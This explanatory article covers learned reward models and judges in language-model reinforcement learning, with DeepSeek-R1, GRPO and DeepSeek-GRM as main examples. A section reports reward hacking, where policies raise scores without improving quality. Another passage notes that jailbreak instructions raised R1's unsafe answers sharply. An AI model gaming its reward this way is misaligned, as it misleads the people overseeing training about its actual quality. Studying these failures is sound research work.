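# Learned reward models in the training of reasoning models, for tasks that no program can check

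## What is a learned reward model, and which tasks have no automatic checker?

A learned reward model is a neural network, usually a language model, that scores another language model's answers during training. Developers use one when no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

The scores feed a procedure called reinforcement learning, which on a language model runs as a loop. A training program draws a prompt from a dataset, and the model in training, the policy, writes one or more answers. Each answer receives a number, the reward. An optimiser then changes the policy's weights so that highly rewarded answers become more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the update to one line:

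$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, and the gradient is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more probable. The factor $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was. The optimiser steps along the gradient if $\Psi$ is positive and against it if $\Psi$ is negative. Most recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

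The training loop needs many rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning models, describes a run with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. Over 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million answers, far more than people could grade by hand. A program can grade answers in mathematics and code, and training with these grades is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many requests to language models fall outside these areas. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 usage study that put open-ended generation, such as advice, brainstorming and creative writing, at 56.4 per cent of use.

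### Where a reward can come from

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) sorts rewards by whether the feedback is human or automated. To work out which rewards a task permits, it is more practical to sort them by what someone has to supply before training can start.

| Somebody supplies | What produces the reward during training |
|---|---|
| A program, such as a test suite | The program itself, an automatic checker |
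| A reference answer | A matching program if the answer has a fixed form; otherwise a model that compares the two texts, a reference-based judge |
| Preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as better | A scalar reward model, which learns from the pairs to output one number per answer |
| Written criteria | A model that reads the answer against the criteria; a rubric grader, if the criteria form a list that it marks item by item |

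"Learned judge" here means any trained model in the right-hand column. The term also covers generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving a verdict and can work from a reference, a comparison or a set of criteria.

A competition problem with a numeric answer is easy to check and uses the first two rows together. The policy puts its final number in an agreed place, and a program compares it with the known answer. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) writes the reward as $r(o, a)$, a rule-based function of the output $o$ and the reference answer $a$.

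A proof in ordinary mathematical prose looks like a close relative, but the method breaks down. The prompt already contains the statement to prove, so every attempt ends on the right line and a matcher has nothing to compare. The quality is all in the steps. Lambert makes a related point about reward models that learn from final-answer labels: the labels do not capture errors in the reasoning. Somebody therefore has to supply step-by-step labels, a reference proof or a marking scheme, and a model has to apply them. (A proof written in a formal language such as Lean is different, since a program can check it.)

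Some medical questions have a reference answer and others do not. For "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?", the judge only has to recognise the reference answer in different words. A patient who describes chest pain and asks what to do could receive many acceptable replies, and a reply can go wrong in several independent ways, so written criteria suit that case better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such criteria in its medical training. Each prompt has a weighted list of them, and a model marks each one as met or unmet.

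A reference answer is of little use for grading a short story, because one good story isn't a standard for judging another. The remaining options are preference pairs and written criteria.

A program can detect fairly well whether the policy refused a request, but not whether it should have. Developers can use written criteria to label responses. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under its guidelines, and trained a scalar model to score single responses. A policy that refused everything would get full marks from this kind of reward alone, so training also needs a reward for helpfulness.

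A program can check only part of some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels each criterion in a list, then uses a program for those that can be checked by matching a value and a model for the "fuzzy" ones. For a story, the program would check the word limit and the model would judge the dialogue. So "no automatic checker" usually means that no program can check the part that matters most.

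### From preference pairs to a score

A scalar reward model is typically a language model with one small layer added, which turns its internal state at the last token into a single number $r(x, y)$. The training data contain no such numbers, only choices between two answers. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the two. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference:

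$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the model scores both answers equally, it gives the observed choice a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

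Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change this loss, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. The gap between two scores measures how confident the model is in their ordering. How reliable that measure is depends on the labels, which can themselves be unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an early study at the AI company Anthropic, researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled the pairs agreed only about 63 per cent of the time.

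### What the optimiser does with the score

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that DeepSeek-R1 used and that many later projects adopted. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which takes the place of $\Psi$ in the update:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

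Subtracting the mean works well for a Bradley–Terry score because it removes the arbitrary constant. Dividing by the standard deviation is more doubtful. As an example, suppose four answers to one prompt receive invented rewards from a checker and from a judge that scores between 0 and 1, and the same judge then scores the same answers a second time.

| Answer | Checker | Advantage | Judge | Advantage | Judge, second run | Advantage |
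|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 0.62 | +1.34 | 0.60 | −0.90 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.60 | −0.45 | 0.61 | +0.30 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0.61 | +0.45 | 0.60 | −0.90 |
| D | 1 | +1 | 0.59 | −1.34 | 0.62 | +1.51 |

The checker's rewards are a full point apart and the judge's lie within 0.03 of each other, yet both produce advantages of about the same size. If the judge were a Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.03 would mean a 50.7 per cent chance that A is better than D, which is close to a coin toss. The division discards that information. In the second run no score moves by more than 0.03, and the update now pushes hard in favour of D and against A. (The figures use the population standard deviation. As *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, some code uses the sample version, which would shrink all of them by the same factor.)

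When all four answers to a mathematics problem are right, the checker gives them identical rewards, so every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. A judge that outputs decimals rarely produces an exact tie, so four equally good stories still cause a full-sized update. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

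*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes model judges that give the same response different scores when only its presentation changes. The best direct test of whether the division causes problems in practice comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 user prompts against a Bradley–Terry reward model, with and without the division. Dropping the division raised the win rate from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, and from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent on a set of creative writing prompts. The error ranges on the second comparison overlap slightly, and another language model graded both, so the evidence for a gain is suggestive rather than conclusive. With 0/1 rewards in mathematics, the division made little difference,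 as expected from the worked example.

Dropping the division also has a drawback. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. With the division, 76 per cent of outputs had the right format, compared with none without it. Practice therefore varies. Motwani and colleagues, who train on fiction with a model as judge, subtract the mean but do not divide.

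Random error of this sort does less damage over many training steps than a single group suggests. Suppose the judge's errors are independent and Gaussian, with the same standard deviation as the answers' true quality. In a large group, an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation above the average still gets an advantage with the right sign about 84 per cent of the time. If the errors are four times as large, the figure falls to about 60 per cent, and the model still learns, but slowly. Errors that always favour the same feature, such as length, do not cancel over thousands of steps.

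### Why anyone trusts a model to judge

Using a language model as a judge rests on an assumption: judging an answer is easier than producing one. Researchers call the difference the generation–verification gap. Motwani and colleagues define it in a form that one can measure. Let $\bar{G}$ be the average quality of a single answer from a model, and let $\bar{V}^{(N)}$ be the average quality of the answer that the same model picks as best from $N$ of its own attempts. The model has a gap if, for some $N$,

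$$\bar{V}^{(N)} - \bar{G} > 0.$$

They tested this on short fiction with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote $N$ stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and kept the one with the most wins. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared that story with one from a single attempt. The chosen story won more than half the time from $N = 2$ onwards, and the margin grew with $N$ and was larger for Qwen3-8B. The experiment shows that the small models' judgments tended to agree with those of a stronger model, but it did not test whether human readers would agree.

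The assumption is firmer for some kinds of task than others. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap. The computational gap applies to problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The factual gap is the difference between recall and recognition. For example, a model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital unprompted. The aesthetic gap applies to work such as fiction, where a model can prefer writing better than its own, but nobody has an objective measure for testing that preference. The tasks that most need a learned judge are often those where the gap is hardest to confirm.

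Davidson and colleagues taught models a fact and then trained them on a changed version. The models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. A model like this, used as a judge, could reward outdated medical advice that it would no longer write itself.

The gap also assumes that the judge has a standard to apply. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that writing out the full set of acceptable answers is itself a form of generation, and that models silently leave some out. A model that can apply a list of criteria well may still write an incomplete one. (The term has a second meaning, which can confuse. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) the gap is the share of problems where a correct answer exists among the samples but the verifier fails to select it, so there a large gap is bad news.)

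### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen when a simple program computes the reward, as well as when a learned judge does. To encourage more varied solutions in mathematics, Li and colleagues multiplied a correctness reward by a simple program's count of unusual four-word sequences. The policy often raised the count by switching language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its average accuracy on a single try fell from 23.4 to 22.5 per cent.

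The failure is harder to see with a learned judge because the judge's score is often the only available measure of quality. In an Anthropic study that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers exposed it by splitting their preference data in half, training a reward model on each half, and training policies against only the first model. Early on, both models' scores showed similar improvement in the policies. At high rewards, the first model's scores showed more improvement than the second's, though larger reward models diverged less.

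That result also limits what we can conclude from a measured generation–verification gap. Picking the best of $N$ stories does not change the policy, so the judge sees only the kind of story the policy ordinarily writes. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. A judge can therefore be accurate on the untrained policy's answers and unreliable a few hundred training steps later.

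## What did DeepSeek-R1 use learned reward models for, and why so briefly?

DeepSeek-R1 is best known for learning to reason from rewards that a program computed, but its training also used learned models to judge answers. DeepSeek built two scalar reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used them only in the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning. It also used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to check some of the training answers against reference solutions.

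According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's team responded to peer reviewers by clarifying technical points, including the kinds of data it had trained on. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper and its supplement give the judge's prompt, the sizes of the datasets and an example of reward hacking.

### The precursor, DeepSeek-V3

R1 starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek had already turned the same base into a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024, and R1's reward models came from that work. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a program gave the reward when fixed rules could validate an answer, because rules are hard to manipulate. In other cases, a reward model fine-tuned from V3's own checkpoints gave it. If a question had a free-form reference answer, this model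 judged whether the response matched it. Otherwise, as in creative writing, it judged the response without a reference.

The preference data for this reward model contained written reasoning as well as verdicts. DeepSeek thinks the reasoning makes the reward model more reliable and lowers the risk of reward hacking on some tasks. This is plausible, because a verdict without reasoning doesn't show why one answer won, and a model can easily learn the wrong reason. But DeepSeek published no comparison with a reward model trained on verdicts alone.

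V3 also judged its own answers to open-ended questions by voting, which means combining several judgments of the same case. DeepSeek measured V3's judgment on RewardBench, a test of how often a judge picks the better of two answers. V3 averaged 87.0 with single judgments and 89.6 with six votes. The best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7, and the best version of GPT-4o scored 86.7. About half of the gain from voting came from the reasoning items, where V3's score rose from 84.3 to 89.2. A program could often have checked those items. Voting made no difference on ordinary chat and added 2.8 points on harder chat.

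Voting cannot remove a bias that all six judgments share. DeepSeek credits the approach to constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. It reports clear gains in subjective evaluations but did not publish results for a V3 trained without the self-feedback, so nobody outside the company can say how large the effect was.

### Why DeepSeek kept reward models away from reasoning

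Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero directly from the base model, using only rule-based rewards. One reward was for a correct result, and another, equally weighted, was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

DeepSeek says it used no neural reward model here because its researchers had observed that policies hack such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole pipeline.

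The helpfulness reward model that DeepSeek later built has the same architecture as R1, which strengthens the argument about compute. GRPO is attractive partly because it doesn't need the value model used in the older PPO algorithm, a second network that predicts future reward and is usually about as large as the policy. A reward model of R1's size adds a network that large back to the training system.

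DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to label steps as right or wrong. Models did not label steps well enough, and human labeling did not scale. According to the supplement, a model-based process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking". The researchers still found process reward models useful for reranking finished answers, and they caution that their own failure does not prove the approach cannot work.

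DeepSeek has published less evidence for the hacking argument than its wording suggests. The only run it documents used the helpfulness model, which never judged mathematics, so readers have to trust the company's account of its experience with reasoning tasks. Still, DeepSeek lost little by not using learned reward models for these tasks, because good checkers existed. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

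R1-Zero was much weaker on tasks that no program can check. Its reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, it scored 24.7, against 70.0 for the ordinary chat model V3. DeepSeek designed the longer R1 pipeline to fix these problems.

### Where a model judges in the R1 pipeline

| Stage | Training | Where a model judges | Resulting model |
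|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions, rewritten to read naturally | Nowhere: rules filter the solutions, and people check the rewriting | Dev1 |
| First reinforcement learning stage | Questions in mathematics, code, science and logic | Nowhere: rules compute every reward | Dev2 |
| Second fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 involve reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 compares some of the reasoning answers with reference answers | Dev3 |
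| Second reinforcement learning stage | 1,700 steps, with general requests added for the last 400 | The helpfulness and safety models score answers to the general requests | DeepSeek-R1 |

In the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek chose questions whose answers a program could check. The 26,000 mathematics questions each have a number, an expression or an equation as the answer, and the 22,000 science questions are multiple choice. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are a large part of mathematics, because their correctness is difficult to determine, and this stage left out fiction for the same reason.

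The second fine-tuning loosened the restriction. Dev2 wrote several answers to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. For some prompts, no rule could decide whether an answer was correct, so DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, a reference answer and the new answer. DeepSeek-V3 wrote an analysis and then labelled the new answer correct or incorrect. To count as correct, an answer had to agree with the reference in both its reasoning and its conclusion. DeepSeek does not report what share of the 600,000 samples DeepSeek-V3 judged.

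In DeepSeek's experience, both rules and a judge model with a reference answer resist reward hacking, and the model works especially well when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence. It probably also helped that V3's verdicts were used here to select examples from Dev2 after it had finished its training stage. If V3 wrongly accepted an answer, one bad example entered the dataset, but Dev2 could not learn from the mistake and produce more answers like it. Reinforcement learning against the same judge would have given Dev2 thousands of chances to do so.

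The filter may matter more than its place in the pipeline suggests. Wang and colleagues say the second fine-tuning continued from Dev2, but DeepSeek's supplement lists V3-Base as the starting point for both rounds. If the supplement is right, the final model could benefit from the first reinforcement learning stage only through the filtered examples.

The other 200,000 or so examples, for writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, did not pass through this filter. For these, DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-V2.5, an earlier model, wrote the responses in V3's data for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. So R1 was trained to imitate approved writing before any reward model scored its own.

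### The helpfulness model

DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, ranked the answers that trained the helpfulness model. It used the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers to difficult user requests. The judge is supposed to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it and correct their mistakes. It should then consider whether each candidate is helpful, relevant and concise, take creativity into account "when needed", and look for missing information. Finally, it gives one of five verdicts, ranging from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other, with a tie in the middle.

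This procedure works better for factual questions, where the judge's own answer can reveal a wrong date, than for short stories. DeepSeek used the resulting reward model for both, since its general prompts ranged from factual questions to creative writing and role-play.

DeepSeek took several precautions against known weaknesses of model judges:

- V3 judged each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, because judges tend to favour a particular position.
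- DeepSeek averaged the four scores and kept the pair only if the difference exceeded 1.
- Across the whole dataset, chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths, so that the reward model could not simply learn to prefer longer ones.

This left 66,000 pairs, all from non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek trained a scalar model with R1's architecture on them for one epoch. The model did not use V3's written explanations to produce its scores. In this respect it is simpler than V3's own reward model, whose training data included the reasoning behind the scores. DeepSeek does not explain the change, but speed may be one reason. A scalar model needs only one pass over a finished answer, while a model that explains its scores has to write out an assessment each time.

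The filter on score differences may remove pairs of answers that are close in quality. If the five possible verdicts run from −2 to +2 (DeepSeek does not give the scale), four verdicts of "slightly better" average exactly 1, and the filter drops the pair. The reward model would then learn mostly from clear contrasts. In GRPO, however, it has to rank several answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt. These answers are often close in quality, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small scoring errors. DeepSeek reports no accuracy figures for the reward model, on close pairs or any others.

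During training, the helpfulness model scored only the final part of a response, the text meant for the user. DeepSeek wanted to judge how useful that text was while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning before it. The drawback is that this reward depends only on the final text, however the policy reasoned to reach it.

### The safety model and the combined reward

The safety model, trained on the 106,000 labelled prompts, scores the whole response because the reasoning can contain harmful content even when the final answer is harmless.

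Every general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and only that dataset's reward model scores the answers to it. Therefore, only the helpfulness prompts train the policy not to refuse too often, and that training has to generalize to the safety prompts.

DeepSeek writes the reward for the second reinforcement learning stage as a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

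$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{model}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The formula describes a mixed batch. A mathematics question gets the reasoning term and a request for a poem gets the general one, where $R_{\text{model}}$ is the score from whichever reward model applies. The language term is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, and it discourages the mixing seen in R1-Zero. (DeepSeek writes the helpfulness reward as a function of two responses, although GRPO needs one number for each. The notation probably reflects the way the model learned from pairs.)

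The language reward lies between 0 and 1, while a score learned from preferences can spread over any range. A lapse into the wrong language hardly affects the ranking of responses in a group if their helpfulness scores differ by several points, but it can change the ranking if they differ by only a few hundredths. DeepSeek does not give the range of its reward models' scores, so the relative influence of the two rewards is unknown.

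### Four hundred steps

The second stage used reasoning data alone for its first 1,300 steps and added general requests and preference rewards only for the last 400. By comparison, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. The first stage used 32 questions per step with 16 answers each, and DeepSeek says the second kept most of the first stage's settings. If the batch size was one of them, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions and about 205,000 answers. Some of those questions were reasoning questions, so the number of general requests must be lower. DeepSeek had collected 66,000 general questions and 12,000 on harmlessness, so training would have used at most about a sixth of them.

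Wang and colleagues say the preference rewards start late because they become feasible only after the earlier stages have made the policy's reasoning solid. DeepSeek itself says it used them only briefly because it found that more steps with the preference signal "may lead to reward hacking". It supports this with a plot in the supplement, which shows the reward rising and performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falling as training against the helpfulness model continues.

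Codeforces is a useful outside measure because test cases decide whether a program works, so a judge's taste cannot explain the fall. But the plot does not quite establish reward hacking, because it contains no independent measure of helpfulness on non-reasoning questions, which the helpfulness model was meant to score. The policy may have learned to write answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not prefer, as DeepSeek suggests. Or its answers to ordinary requests may really have improved while its programming got worse, since a reward that ignores the reasoning does nothing to maintain it. Human comparisons of answers from early and late in the run could separate the two explanations. The Anthropic study that split its preference data came closer to a direct test, because it could check the first reward model's scores against those of a second.

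Stopping early makes sense under both explanations. The choice of 400 steps is harder to defend, since DeepSeek reports no results for 200 or 800.

### How much did the reward models achieve?

The second reinforcement learning stage turned Dev3 into the final R1, and some scores rose sharply.

| Benchmark | What grades it | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | A model, GPT-4 Turbo | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
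| Arena-Hard | A model, GPT-4 Turbo | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | Rules | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Answer matching | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | Test cases | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper published in Nature, that the main advances at this stage were in instruction following and user preference. Scores rose by 25 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard, though the paper gives these gains as per cent. They call the improvements in mathematics and code marginal, and attribute this to the amount of earlier reasoning training. "Marginal" is fair for AIME, but on Codeforces the share of human contestants ahead of the model fell from 7.9 to 3.7 per cent.

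It is unclear how much the reward models contributed to the two big jumps, because the stage changed several things at once. It began with 1,300 steps of further reasoning training, and DeepSeek then introduced new kinds of prompts along with the reward models. DeepSeek did not run the same stage without the reward models for comparison.

The earlier checkpoints give partial evidence about what caused the later gains. Between Dev1 and Dev2, the policy went through reinforcement learning on reasoning alone, and AlpacaEval rose by only 5.7 points while Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. Reasoning training therefore probably doesn't explain the later gains of 25.5 and 16.7 points. This suggests that the final 400 steps caused them, though it cannot separate the effect of the preference scores from that of the new prompts.

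The grading is a second reason for doubt. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, judged both benchmarks. DeepSeek showed it only the final part of each response, which is also the only part the helpfulness model scored. The overlap is greater for Arena-Hard, because V3 had ranked the training pairs using that benchmark's prompt format. The reward model therefore learned to predict verdicts much like those used to score Arena-Hard, and a policy trained on its scores should do well on that benchmark even if people see less improvement.

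The scores show no sign that this particular overlap inflated the result. Dev3 was 24.4 points short of a perfect score on Arena-Hard, and the last stage closed 68 per cent of that gap. On AlpacaEval, whose format DeepSeek did not use for the training pairs, it closed 67 per cent of the gap. The comparison is rough, and it does not address the broader worry that V3 and GPT-4 Turbo may rate the same kinds of answers highly. AlpacaEval does correct for length, which removes one such shared bias.

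Evidence that does not depend on a model judge supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. On IFEval, where rules check whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, the score rose by 5.2 points from Dev3 to R1. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking in late January 2025. The votes show that people liked R1, but they cannot show how much of its appeal came from the last stage of training, because Dev3 was never included.

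There is even less evidence about the effect of the safety model, because DeepSeek published no safety results for Dev3. On DeepSeek's own test set, the final R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of questions, compared with 17.6 per cent for V3, and refused slightly less often. When DeepSeek added instructions designed to get around the model's safeguards, R1's unsafe share rose to 85.9 per cent and V3's to 36.4 per cent. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels agreed with people's in more than 95 per cent of sampled cases. R1 may have been even less safe before training with the safety reward, but a few hundred steps were evidently not enough to make it robust. In DeepSeek's own service, V3 also reviews conversations that contain suspicious keywords and can have them withdrawn. With this review, R1's unsafe share with the added instructions fell to 4.3 per cent.

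### What remained unsolved for writing

In its conclusion, *DeepSeek-R1* states that dependable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that a policy becomes more likely to find shortcuts the longer it trains against one. Even the reference-based judge, which DeepSeek's researchers trusted for short factual answers, generalised poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. For R1, they therefore relied on supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only "hundreds of steps". They describe scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge and hope that someone will find a robust reward model.

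## How does a generative reward model judge an answer?

A generative reward model writes an assessment, and a program extracts a score from it. R1's helpfulness model, by contrast, output only a number. About three months after R1's release, researchers from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University described DeepSeek-GRM, a generative judge for general requests, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They built it on Gemma-2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters.

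### From text to a number

DeepSeek-GRM judges in four steps:

1. It receives the user's request and one or more answers.
2. It writes a few principles that a good answer to this request should satisfy.
3. It writes a critique of the answers in light of those principles.
4. It gives each answer a whole-number score, normally from 1 to 10, which a program reads off.

In symbols, with $x$ for the request, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the answers and $C$ for everything the judge writes:

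$$C \sim r_\theta(x, y_1, \dots, y_n), \qquad (S_1, \dots, S_n) = f_{\text{extract}}(C)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the judge samples its text, so a second run can produce another critique and other scores. A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time. (Some "semi-scalar" models write a critique first, and a small added layer then turns it into a number.)

The principles help only if they are good. On a difficult chat test, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1 per cent of the time without principles, 75.9 per cent with principles it had written itself, and 77.8 per cent with a set filtered to keep only principles that had led to the correct verdict. This filter needs the correct verdicts in advance, so the result shows only what good principles could do. DeepSeek-GRM's training is meant to teach the judge to write such principles unaided.

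To see what the writing adds, Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry model from the same base on compatible data.

| Benchmark | Bradley–Terry model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| PPE Preference (crowdsourced preferences) | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE Correctness (tasks with a checkable answer) | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 57.9 | 69.0 |
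| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 |

The generative judge's lead in the overall average is small and may be an error. The paper's detailed RewardBench scores for the Bradley–Terry model average 87.1, not 81.7, which suggests that someone swapped two rows. With 87.1, the Bradley–Terry model's overall average would be 70.0 and the generative judge's lead would disappear.

The two models have different weaknesses, though. In picking the most harmless of several answers, the scalar model was right 33.6 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-GRM 57.0 per cent. DeepSeek-GRM did worst on code, where it picked the right program over a wrong one 50.1 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A judge that reads text can also take a reference answer as input, if one exists. With references, DeepSeek-GRM's score on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8 to 91.6.

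### Scoring answers alone or side by side

A pointwise judge gives each answer its own score, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two answers. DeepSeek-GRM outputs pointwise scores, but it receives all the answers together and can compare them before scoring them.

Generative reward models judge long texts much more accurately when they read the competing answers together. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on research reports written by AI agents. On pairs of reports, the judges were on average 24.8 points more accurate when they saw both together than when they scored each alone. On groups of four, the difference was 28.4 points. Judges that scored reports alone repeatedly gave the same few scores, most often 80 and 85, so reports of clearly different quality tied. If all the answers in a GRPO group receive the same score, the policy gets no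 training signal from that group.

Pairwise judging compares two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. Comparing every answer with every other one would provide these scores, but eight answers make 28 pairs. The Chinese company StepFun uses fewer comparisons for its open model. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the judge compares each new answer with one fixed reference response to the same prompt. The reference does not have to be correct, because it serves only as a point of comparison.

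StepFun's judge reasons in writing and then outputs a confidence score for the new answer's chance of winning. The training system converts this score into a Bradley–Terry win rate, which becomes the reward. If the confidence $c$ is on the usual log-odds scale, the conversion is

$$R = \sigma(c - \text{length penalty})$$

A confidence of 2 gives a reward of 0.88, and a length penalty of 1 lowers it to 0.73. The penalty stops the policy from raising its reward by writing ever longer answers. Answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get a reward of zero.

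Because $\sigma$ flattens at high values, better answers hardly raise the reward once the policy beats its reference almost every time. For example, confidences of 5 and 6 give rewards of 0.993 and 0.998. A fixed reference therefore has to be strong enough that the policy doesn't reach this point before training ends.

### Order bias and voting

Judges of research reports are also subject to order bias, which DeepSeek had guarded against when labelling R1's preference pairs. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, reordering the reports changed accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. DeepSeek-GRM's developers shuffle the answers before each judgment, which turns a constant bias into random error that repeated judgments can average out. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) instead had the judge compare each pair of stories in both orders and discarded the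 pair if the verdicts cancelled out.

Repeated judgments also make the scores finer. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from $k$ independent critiques:

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

One critique can give only ten different scores, while the sum of scores from 32 critiques can range from 32 to 320. DeepSeek-V3 had already used voting on its own open-ended answers, but DeepSeek-GRM was trained with voting in mind and adds a filter called a meta RM. This scalar model predicts whether a critique reached the right verdict, and only the half of the critiques rated most likely to be right counts toward the vote.

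| Critiques per case | Plain voting | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

These are averages over the four benchmarks in the earlier comparison. The score with one critique is 67.9 here rather than 69.9 because voting requires some randomness in how the critiques are written. Eight filtered critiques scored higher than 32 unfiltered ones. The semi-scalar alternative gained only 0.3 points from eight votes, because its score barely changed even when its critique changed a lot.

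Liu and colleagues conclude that sampling more judgments from a reward model can substitute for using a larger one. On RewardBench, their 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5 when it combined 32 judgments by vote, and a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 with a single judgment. The comparison somewhat favors the smaller model, because the larger one was fine-tuned on only 50,000 examples and received no reinforcement learning.

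### What it costs to judge every sample

A generative judge writes its assessment token by token, and the policy cannot learn from the answer until the judge has finished. DeepSeek-GRM's developers say that it is much less efficient than scalar models of the same size, and that this hinders its use in large-scale reinforcement learning. Running eight critiques in parallel takes little longer than running one, but it uses eight times the computation.

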